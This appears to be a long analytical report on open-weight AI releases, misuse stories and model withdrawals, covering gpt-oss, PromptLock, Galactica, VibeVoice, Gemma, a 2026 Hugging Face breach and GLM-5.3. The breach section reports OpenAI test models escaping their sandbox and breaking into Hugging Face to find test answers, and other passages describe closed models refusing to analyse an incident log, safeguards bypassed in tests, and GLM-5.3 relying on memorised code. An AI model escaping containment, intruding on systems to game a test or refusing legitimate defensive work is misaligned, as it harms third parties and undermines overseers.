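Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their refusals deliberately removed appeared soon after the release. This would have alarmed anyone who had counted on the model's safety training, especially since the released model refused harmful requests about as reliably as o4-mini.

OpenAI had assumed that people would share uncensored copies of gpt-oss. For its test, it started with a version that almost never refused and made it more capable, which most people who share uncensored models don't attempt. The copies therefore don't contradict its conclusion about biological weapons and major cyberattacks. They matter more for the harms that the rule leaves out, such as harassment and fraud, where a person may need only a fluent model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's worst-case tests can't show how much gpt-oss has added to those harms.

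### The ransomware that came from a university

The first widely reported misuse story about gpt-oss came three weeks after the model's release. On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET announced the "first known AI-powered ransomware", malicious software that can lock a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. The program, which ESET called PromptLock, used the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to write new harmful code on each infected computer. Because the model ran locally, OpenAI could not detect this use.

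ITPro's headline, which began *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware*, also named OpenAI's model. It linked a famous developer to a crime in a single sentence, though it did not blame the company. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET stressed it had not seen PromptLock in any real attack. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

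Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. Doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The Hacker News (2025) added a correction to its article. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records that the prototype had caused no actual harm.

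The feared misuse story appeared almost at once, but it involved no actual crime, and the model was gpt-oss-20b, the less capable of the two. OpenAI had concentrated its worst-case tests on gpt-oss-120b, which makes sense for assessing catastrophic harm. But a ransomware author wants a model that runs on an ordinary victim's computer, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model may therefore be more likely to make the news, even if the larger one is more likely to cause a disaster.

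PromptLock doesn't seem to have done OpenAI lasting damage, perhaps partly because the story was corrected early. The damage could have been much worse if a hospital had lost its records to the same program. No real attack with gpt-oss appears to have drawn wide coverage since. That could be because few people have used gpt-oss for serious harm, or because investigators rarely learn which model a criminal ran in private.

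### No successor so far

OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by late 2026, or announced that it was withholding one. In spring 2026 a user was still asking for a new version in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on the company's forum. In August 2026 OpenAI used gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, to measure the speed of its new chip, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The models it released that autumn, such as GPT-6, were closed.

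PromptLock probably doesn't explain the gap, since it was a minor embarrassment and OpenAI has never cited it as a reason to stop. Commercial reasons could explain it, as they could explain the years before gpt-oss. The rule itself could also explain it, at least for the strongest models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI said a model at this level needed stronger safeguards, which users could remove if they had the weights.

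A smaller model might still pass, but Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought safe open releases would then need better public defences against biological and cyber attacks, as well as new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

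## Galactica, VibeVoice and Gemma: access withdrawn after complaints

OpenAI left gpt-oss online after the PromptLock story. Meta, Microsoft and Google, by contrast, each cut off part of the access to a model they had already published when complaints or signs of misuse appeared. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the companies mostly withdrew other things, such as a demonstration, code or a web page.

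| Model | What the developer withdrew | How long it had been public | Problems cited | What people could still get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Galactica | Public demo | 15 to 17 November 2022 | Many false or offensive outputs, posted by users | All the weights |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice | Code and the larger model | 25 August to 4 September 2025 | "Instances" of unintended use, with no number | Official weights of the smaller model, and unofficial copies of the rest |
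| Google's Gemma | Access through AI Studio | At most 20 months, to 31 October 2025 | Two false stories, cited by a senator | The weights and a programming interface |

Only Microsoft's VibeVoice case clearly concerns misuse. The complaints about Galactica and Gemma were mostly about false answers, the same problem Google's leaders had feared with LaMDA.

### Galactica

Meta built Galactica to help scientists find and summarise what others had written, and trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from papers, textbooks and encyclopedias. The largest version had 120 billion parameters and did well on the tests of the time. Ross Taylor and colleagues reported in *Galactica* (2022) that the model solved 20.4% of a set of hard mathematics problems, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM.

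The public demo opened on a Tuesday, and scientists soon noticed that Galactica cited papers that didn't exist and credited them to real authors. Vice reported that Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased but authoritative in tone. Other users tried to make it produce embarrassing text. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) describes one who had it write an encyclopedia entry about a fictional paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. People also complained about Meta's filter for offensive content, because searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

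Meta took the demo down early on Thursday. It thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The crushed-glass entry could fairly be called misuse, but Black had used Galactica much as Meta intended.

Anyone could still download Galactica after Meta halted the demo, although *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that researchers would have to ask for the models. The page history of Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022) shows that on 18 November Hugging Face staff switched off the box for trying the model but left the weights in place. Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, with a warning about made-up answers and 701 downloads in the previous month.

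Joelle Pineau, the Meta vice president who later played down ChatBIT, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company had removed the Galactica demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". That may not be the whole explanation, since Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the true reasons would astonish people, but that he didn't feel able to give them.

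Taylor was more forthcoming about the launch. He said his team of about eight wanted to learn quickly what people would ask such a model, and took the risk knowing that the public might not be ready for it, "especially with the Meta branding". In remarks quoted by Willison (2023), he admitted that the team had been overstretched and had released a demo without checks, relying on four disclaimers about false output. They had also chosen a setting that made the demo's prose more varied but its citations less accurate.

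Taylor doubts that a better model would have changed the outcome. People still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and he thinks the breakthrough had to come from a company with less "reputational baggage". ChatGPT appeared two weeks later with the same tendency to invent things and became one of the fastest-growing services ever. This supports Taylor only partly, because Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented reference is about the worst possible mistake, while OpenAI launched a general chatbot.

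### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a written script into a spoken conversation, such as a podcast, of up to 90 minutes with as many as four voices. One of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen language models processes the text and the flow of the dialogue, and a second component generates the detailed sound. Microsoft made such long recordings practical by compressing speech to 7.5 frames a second. At that rate, 90 minutes is 40,500 frames, which fits within the roughly 64,000 tokens that the smaller version can handle at once.

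Users can give VibeVoice a sample of a real person's voice to imitate. Microsoft warned in its documentation about impersonation, fraud and disinformation before it withdrew anything.

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and added the weights of the larger version a day later. It deleted the larger version and the code on 4 September, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup of the code that a user had saved about two days earlier. The project's page came back the next day without the code. In a note on that page, *VibeVoice* (Microsoft, 2025), the company says it had discovered "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

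Microsoft did not say how many instances it had found, what people had done or whether anyone had been hurt, and it didn't mention a complaint or a news report. The obvious guess is that users imitated real people's voices. If so, Microsoft may have acted because of the harm or to withdraw the model before a newspaper found out, but its note is too short to tell which.

The note originally said that Microsoft had disabled the code "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No company could be confident of that while copies of the code were circulating. The current version omits the condition and says only that Microsoft removed the code.

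Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page still offered the smaller version's weights in August 2026. According to *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies, these weights can imitate voices in the same way as the larger version. Anyone with the backup code could therefore still clone voices using weights that Microsoft supplied.

The larger version didn't disappear either. Somebody had uploaded a copy by 4 September, and Microsoft's licence let anyone pass it on. A compressed edition for ordinary computers, cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, had 1,890 downloads in one month in spring 2026. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapted the model to work with the popular Transformers software library. Two days after the deletion, the maker of the code backup was promising unofficial tools for training the model further.

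### Gemma

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Doolpa's *Google Releases Gemma 4* (2026) dates the first version to February 2024. People could also use Gemma in a browser through AI Studio, Google's website for developers to try its models.

At a US Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, raised the case of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Gemma had generated false claims that Starbuck was accused of child rape and that Blackburn had publicly defended him. A Google vice president replied that language models "will hallucinate", meaning they sometimes present invented things as fact. In a letter to Sundar Pichai the next day, Blackburn (2025) added a second example. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had generated a false sexual-misconduct allegation from a 1987 campaign, with links to news stories that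 did not exist. The year of the campaign was also wrong.

Blackburn told Google to shut Gemma down until it could control the model. She published the letter on Friday 31 October, and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio a few hours later, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google didn't name her. It said that Gemma was not meant to answer consumers' factual questions and that the company wanted to "prevent this confusion", as Analytics Insight's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Marsha Blackburn Defamation Storm* reports. Developers could still use the model through an API.

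Google withdrew access to Gemma after a complaint. "One wild response was all it took," according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). The case resembles the feared single misuse story, but it involved no misuse and the complaint came from a senator. Google would probably have acted more slowly for a private citizen. Fortune (2025) advised technology companies to check that a new model wouldn't defame lawmakers before releasing it.

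Blackburn was not satisfied with the removal and wrote to Google again three weeks later, in a letter excerpted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so closing one website did "nothing" to stop them. She was right about the weights, but her figure of more than 200 million people who had downloaded Gemma is less reliable. It is probably a count of downloads, and one developer can download a model many times.

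Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main closed model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent such answers and had chosen to release Gemma without the necessary safeguards. A single question is weak evidence, but the result was awkward for Google, which by her account had called such errors unavoidable. Two examples are not enough to support her further claim that Google's models are biased against conservatives. A fair test would ask the same questions about politicians of both parties.

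### What withdrawal can achieve once copies exist

Taking down a website is a reasonable response to false information. People who find a chat window under Google's or Meta's name may well believe it, while people who download and install a language model are more likely to know that it makes things up. Meta and Google therefore dealt with a good part of the complaint while leaving the weights public, and they also removed the easiest way to produce an embarrassing screenshot.

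Misuse is harder to stop by withdrawing a model. Microsoft had the most serious reason to withdraw its model and withdrew the most, but someone planning a fraud has a strong incentive to look for a copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a month would use a voice model to deceive someone. Twenty are professionals who each steal $50,000, and the other 980 are amateurs who each do $100 of harm. After the withdrawal, 600 of the amateurs don't bother to find a copy. The number of people misusing the model falls by 60%, but total harm falls by only about 5%, from $1,098,000 to $1,038,000.

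The company's risk of bad publicity might fall much further. In the worked example at the start, where every user is equally likely to cause a misuse story, losing 60% of the users would cut the yearly chance of one from 63% to 33%. Withdrawal can therefore protect a company more than it protects the public. But if most of the damage is harassment by bored teenagers, putting off casual users could prevent a great deal of it.

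Withdrawing a model can also signal to websites and businesses that the developer considers some use unacceptable, and they may decline to support that use. Microsoft never said which use had led it to withdraw VibeVoice. This weakened the signal, and other makers of voice models couldn't learn from the incident which safeguard had been missing.

But a company that withdraws access to end a news story may prompt another one. Vice ran a headline saying Facebook had pulled its science AI because it was "broken and terrible". Senator Marsha Blackburn's office circulated a report of Gemma's removal in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), along with a new statement from her accusing Google of smearing conservatives.

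Withdrawing access also hinders researchers. Black and the other critics found Galactica's faults within two days because anybody could type in a question. Without the demo, they would have needed their own hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version takes up 240 gigabytes, three times the memory of one high-end Nvidia chip, though the smallest versions could run on an ordinary computer. Taylor's team lost the questions it had hoped to learn from, and a year later Pineau was still getting requests for the model.

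The missing VibeVoice code makes Microsoft's results harder to check. The ICLR conference chose the work for a talk in 2026, but scientists who want to reproduce the speech generation have to rely on strangers' backups. Those backups reduce the loss to research, but also weaken the protection against misuse that withdrawing the code was meant to provide.

### What the companies released next

Meta doesn't appear to have reopened the Galactica demo, and the criticism influenced the restricted release of LLaMA three months later. When someone asked LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, he answered that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face", as VentureBeat reports. Senior figures at companies rarely say so plainly that a hostile reception led them to restrict a model. Still, this was a retort on social media,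 and LeCun was complaining about critics rather than misuse. LLaMA soon leaked, which made the restriction pointless. Pineau's milder lesson from Galactica was that Meta should manage expectations and publish a guide to responsible use.

Microsoft had not restored the original speech-generation code by March 2026, but it kept publishing VibeVoice models. In December 2025 it released a smaller one that speaks in real time. To reduce the risk of fake recordings, Microsoft (2025) supplied ready-made voices in an encoded form and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the company. In January 2026 it added a model that turns speech into text, which is of little use to an impersonator. Restricting a model from its release is more likely to work than withdrawing it later, because there are no unrestricted copies of it. But people can still download the older model and use it to imitate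 voices freely.

Gemma returned to AI Studio within about five months. The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 April that Google had launched Gemma 4, with the two largest versions available in AI Studio and the weights free to download. Google also adopted a more permissive licence. Google's *Gemma 4* reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models since 2024 and more than 100,000 variants made by other people. Google cannot correct the variants built on earlier versions, and some of them may still give the answer that Blackburn complained about.

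## The Hugging Face breach and the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which still hosts Galactica and VibeVoice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, left open whether the agent ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. If it had run on an open model, the break-in would have very nearly fit the argument's prediction of a single misuse story. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, and that two of its closed models had broken in during an internal test.

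In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, reporters had covered both GLM-5.3, which alarmed experts but had no known victims, and a break-in by closed models.

### A break-in by closed models

OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable prototype could attack computer systems (OpenAI, 2026). To measure the most they could do, it had made both models less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that protect its public products. The models escaped their closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

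Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It reported the break-in to the police before anyone there knew that the intruder belonged to a company it worked with.

To investigate the breach, Hugging Face needed to go through a record of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading closed models through their programming interfaces, but they refused because the record was full of real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

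Hugging Face then analyzed the record with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had published on 16 June. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of a Claude model released four months earlier. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the record outside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

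This was good publicity for open weights, but Hugging Face wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed model could have done the work if its developer had already approved Hugging Face as a trusted user. OpenAI has a programme for approving trusted users and added Hugging Face to it afterwards.

### Who took the blame

For the first five days, nobody had named a culprit. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model had drawn even more attention than the attack. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, wrote that the American models' guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a company in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious files. Both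 men already held these views, and Delangue's business depends on open models. But the first AI developers to receive any blame were those whose safeguards had refused to handle attack code, as safeguards are broadly meant to do.

After OpenAI's announcement, the headlines named OpenAI. A typical one was *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), a *New York Times* story carried by the Irish Times. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that the company had "tough questions to answer". Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the announcement a confession. OpenAI had given it a milder title, in which the two companies "partner to address" a security incident. The phrase "went rogue" also helped OpenAI slightly, because it makes the models sound like disobedient employees and draws attention away from the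 people who had removed their safeguards.

Other outlets emphasised that GLM-5.2 was Chinese. The *South China Morning Post* published *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026), which used Z.ai's Chinese name, and TechRadar published *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). These headlines gave GLM-5.2 more credit than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face said that its own monitoring had caught the intruder and that it had used GLM-5.2 to analyse what the intruder had done.

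GLM-5.2 had received very different coverage a month earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that the model made advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible. Coverage thus presented the model as a threat in June and a rescuer in July, though no one had tied it to a crime in either month. Its reputation changed within about four weeks, whereas the argument assumes that one memorable story fixes a model's reputation.

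The breach was an accident in OpenAI's own test, not a story of misuse by someone outside the company. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Keeping a model closed, or even secret, did not prevent a widely reported incident with the developer's name in the headline. OpenAI would have run such tests whatever its policy on releasing weights.

OpenAI responded by tightening control of its research systems, which it said would slow its work. It cut off its own researchers' access to the prototype and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess how the models had behaved. A week after the announcement, it disclosed that its models had also entered a few accounts on other services, though it had found nothing else as serious. It did not announce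 that it would withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The July dispute over Chinese open models

The breach came during a dispute over Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out the same week Hugging Face disclosed the breach, had performed nearly as well as the best American models, and some US officials reportedly wanted to restrict Chinese open weights. The US government had already used export controls in June to block two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking, Forlini reports.

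The incident gave opponents of a ban an example. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argued that a ban would have stopped an American company from defending itself with the tool that worked. Sherman accepted that Chinese models might contain hidden flaws and could undercut American competitors, but thought officials should judge models by what they do in particular situations rather than by nationality. Sherman slightly overstated the case, because under a ban Hugging Face could still have tried an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. That model was a year old and weaker, but it might have been good enough to read a log.

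On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging the US government not to restrict open models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories in the first few days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August and reported that Microsoft had organised the letter. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, whereas many people can examine an open model and fix its faults. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output, as a normal technique.

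The first of these points hardly needed more evidence after the previous week's events at OpenAI. The second is weaker because, although outsiders can find a fault in an open model, the developer can't install the correction on copies that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI signed the letter. Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) on 22 July, but by the weekend OpenAI and Google had both joined the side supporting open models. OpenAI may have found it awkward at that moment to argue that closed models were the safe ones, though this is a guess. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that had declined to sign.

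Many of the people in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, and free models of similar quality threaten that business. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, relayed an anonymous source's claim that every few months, leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights. This is weak evidence, and the source did not name the laboratories.

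### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not make anyone safer, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal.

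Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could be riskier in this case, because developers lose control of them.

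He proposed stopping sales of advanced chips to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wrote that tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and that nobody should assume the answer. He therefore rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years.

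Mandatory tests are different from a ban, but they might have the same effect on the strongest open models. If a government's test counted only the safeguards that users can't remove, as OpenAI's framework did for gpt-oss, a dangerous open model would fail where an equally capable closed one might pass. Such a rule could be a fair response to a real difference or a convenient one for Anthropic, depending on how dangerous the models are, and Amodei was at least asking for somebody to measure that danger. He also favoured exempting less capable models, which would spare most universities and start-ups.

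Amodei did not mention fear of bad publicity as a reason for keeping Anthropic's models closed. In this dispute, the bad publicity came from staying closed. People had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its profits, and Amodei had to deny it in public. Axios wrote that the company's unusual positions had strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners just as it was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI had met similar resentment over GPT-2 in 2019. Staying closed appears to hurt a company's reputation more when all of its competitors have signed a letter in favour of openness.

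### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. The model has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, partly on cybersecurity tasks.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was clearly worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known weaknesses in code, it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a weakness into an attack, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. But GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench two months earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Z.ai did not intend such a large jump and that the model picked up the skill through reward-based training.

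Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. The company would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA, a business news site, described this as a "trusted access" programme for the most sensitive functions, open to partners and verified users.

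Z.ai then published the weights, arguing that defenders needed them. If attackers can find weaknesses everywhere, the company wrote, the world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said that its models had already found more than 2,400. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the number at 2,436 in 269 projects, found with two Chinese universities and several security companies. Z.ai also acknowledged that once the weights were public it could not control how people changed or used them.

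This was a staged release, like GPT-2's, but OpenAI had taken nearly nine months. Two weeks is long enough to test a model's refusals but very short for repairing the world's software. The 269 projects averaged nine flaws each, and after maintainers write a fix, users still have to install it. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was holding back the full model's. By early September it had published the full model as well.

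Anthropic, by contrast, had limited a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, to approved defenders in April and never published the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. If GLM-5.3 was roughly as capable, as Fasano and colleagues say, the defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a comparable model.

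Z.ai did not cite fear for its reputation as a reason for the delay, and its behaviour makes that motive unlikely. It trained the model to be good at hacking, published the scores and invited comparison with Mythos. Much of the alarming coverage that followed repeated what Z.ai had said about itself. The company had also benefited financially from its earlier openness. By late June its shares had risen more than 2,000% since their listing in January, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. They fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, a small move for such a volatile stock, and KrASIA did not attribute the fall to safety concerns.

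### What the testers found

Once the weights were public, anybody could test them. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, Anthropic on 29 September, and Irregular, an AI security research company, in late October.

| Tester | Headline result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| CAISI | The most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks |
| Anthropic | Strong ability to build complete attacks; simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests |
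| Irregular | Completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, and refused none |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a competing product, and Fasano and colleagues report that the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), from the news site Newsroom America, reported the warning as part of a dispute with large sums at stake on both sides. But CAISI and Irregular do not sell chatbots, and they also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) writes that Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a hosting company's blog post on Anthropic's warning, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts,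 compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's interest matters more for its inferences than for its test results. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, but concede that defenders can benefit from the same abilities. They tested the model but did not measure either effect. The figures on safeguards also matter less for an open model than for a closed one, since anyone determined enough could retrain GLM-5.3 to stop refusing. Irregular did not need to retrain it, because the official version attempted everything it was given.

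Some evidence suggests the danger was smaller than the most alarming headlines implied. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and all 13 were simulations. In a separate test of finding flaws in public code, the model used memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so its score partly measures memory. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 half a year behind the best closed models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier used different tests to put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and noted that the gap had been six to ten months in 2025.

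A gap of half a year gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to find weaknesses first. But a capability that alarms people in a closed model in spring will probably be available for download by autumn.

### Lambert's claim, and his second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued since April that people were exaggerating the danger of open models. In the newsletter's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that an open model as good as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, which had been more hypothetical. On 6 October he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed.

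Lambert added that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the release would have led to more attacks and been bad for society, but that it would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a sudden new danger. He thought the people warning about open weights had made a testable prediction that was about to turn out false.

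In what people in the industry called "Black October", researchers disclosed within about a week a series of critical weaknesses in widely used software, including the code-hosting service GitLab. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. By 25 October, on his podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert was discussing whether he had been wrong.

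Lambert (2026) gave a partial answer on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He wrote that he largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and that he was no expert on security. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as an expensive and laborious change in how the whole industry maintains its software. He gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, but still objected to those who had predicted disaster. One podcast host had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products, and that public infrastructure had kept working.

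Lambert's two posts differ more in tone than in facts. Much of the new evidence in October consisted of disclosed weaknesses, which are often a success for defenders, who have found them and can fix them. Lambert interprets the strain on security teams this way, as a sign that the system is working. A rise in disclosures also isn't evidence that GLM-5.3 in particular was responsible, since closed models had been finding flaws by the thousand since spring. Lambert also mentions that researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. He counts the attack as only one stage of causing harm, because a real criminal would still have had to lure victims to a prepared website.

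He doesn't fully address a weakness in the first post, where he treated a month without visible harm as evidence that there was little harm. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and investigators need time to publish what they find. Recorded Future's report on Russian propaganda written with Llama came out two years after the first Llama leaked. A quiet September is therefore only weak evidence of little harm, though it counts more against forecasts of immediate collapse.

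### Has anyone traced an attack to GLM-5.3?

No investigator appears to have publicly and reliably traced a real attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco had found no such case as of 6 October, and Lambert mentioned none when he reconsidered his position on 30 October, though he had good reason to. The Firefox attack was done as research, and Irregular's attacks were simulations.

This could mean that there were no serious attacks with GLM-5.3, or that there were some and nobody could tell. The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, a capable security team and outside specialists, but after days of work it still did not know which model it was dealing with. The public found out because OpenAI's staff had noticed something odd and the company announced it. If a criminal had done the same with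 downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to check, and the model might never have been identified.

The difficulty of tracing attacks to open models gives some protection to a company worried about its reputation. The developer of a closed model can trace an attack to its own model and will then be under pressure to say so, while the publisher of an open model often knows no more than the victim does. The same difficulty weakens Lambert's test, because his opponents' prediction can be shown false only if attacks with open models would be visible, and many wouldn't be. Counting all serious attacks before and after the weights came out would avoid having to trace each one, but closed models were improving over the same months, so the count could not separate their effect from GLM-5.3's.

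News organisations raised the risk of misuse without waiting for an attack. Four days after the announcement, ChinaTechNews republished a Wired article as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It said that GLM-5.3 could cause problems if criminals used it, but might also be a gift to companies that wanted to secure their systems. In the same week Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the letter in favour of open weights three weeks earlier.

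AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) is accurate, but a hurried reader might remember the cyberattacks and forget that they took place in controlled tests. Axios's August article mentioned that researchers had found "open-source AI agents" behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. It mentioned Z.ai within a few lines of that attack but did not connect the two. As with GPT-2, the press linked a named model to harmful use before there was any to report.

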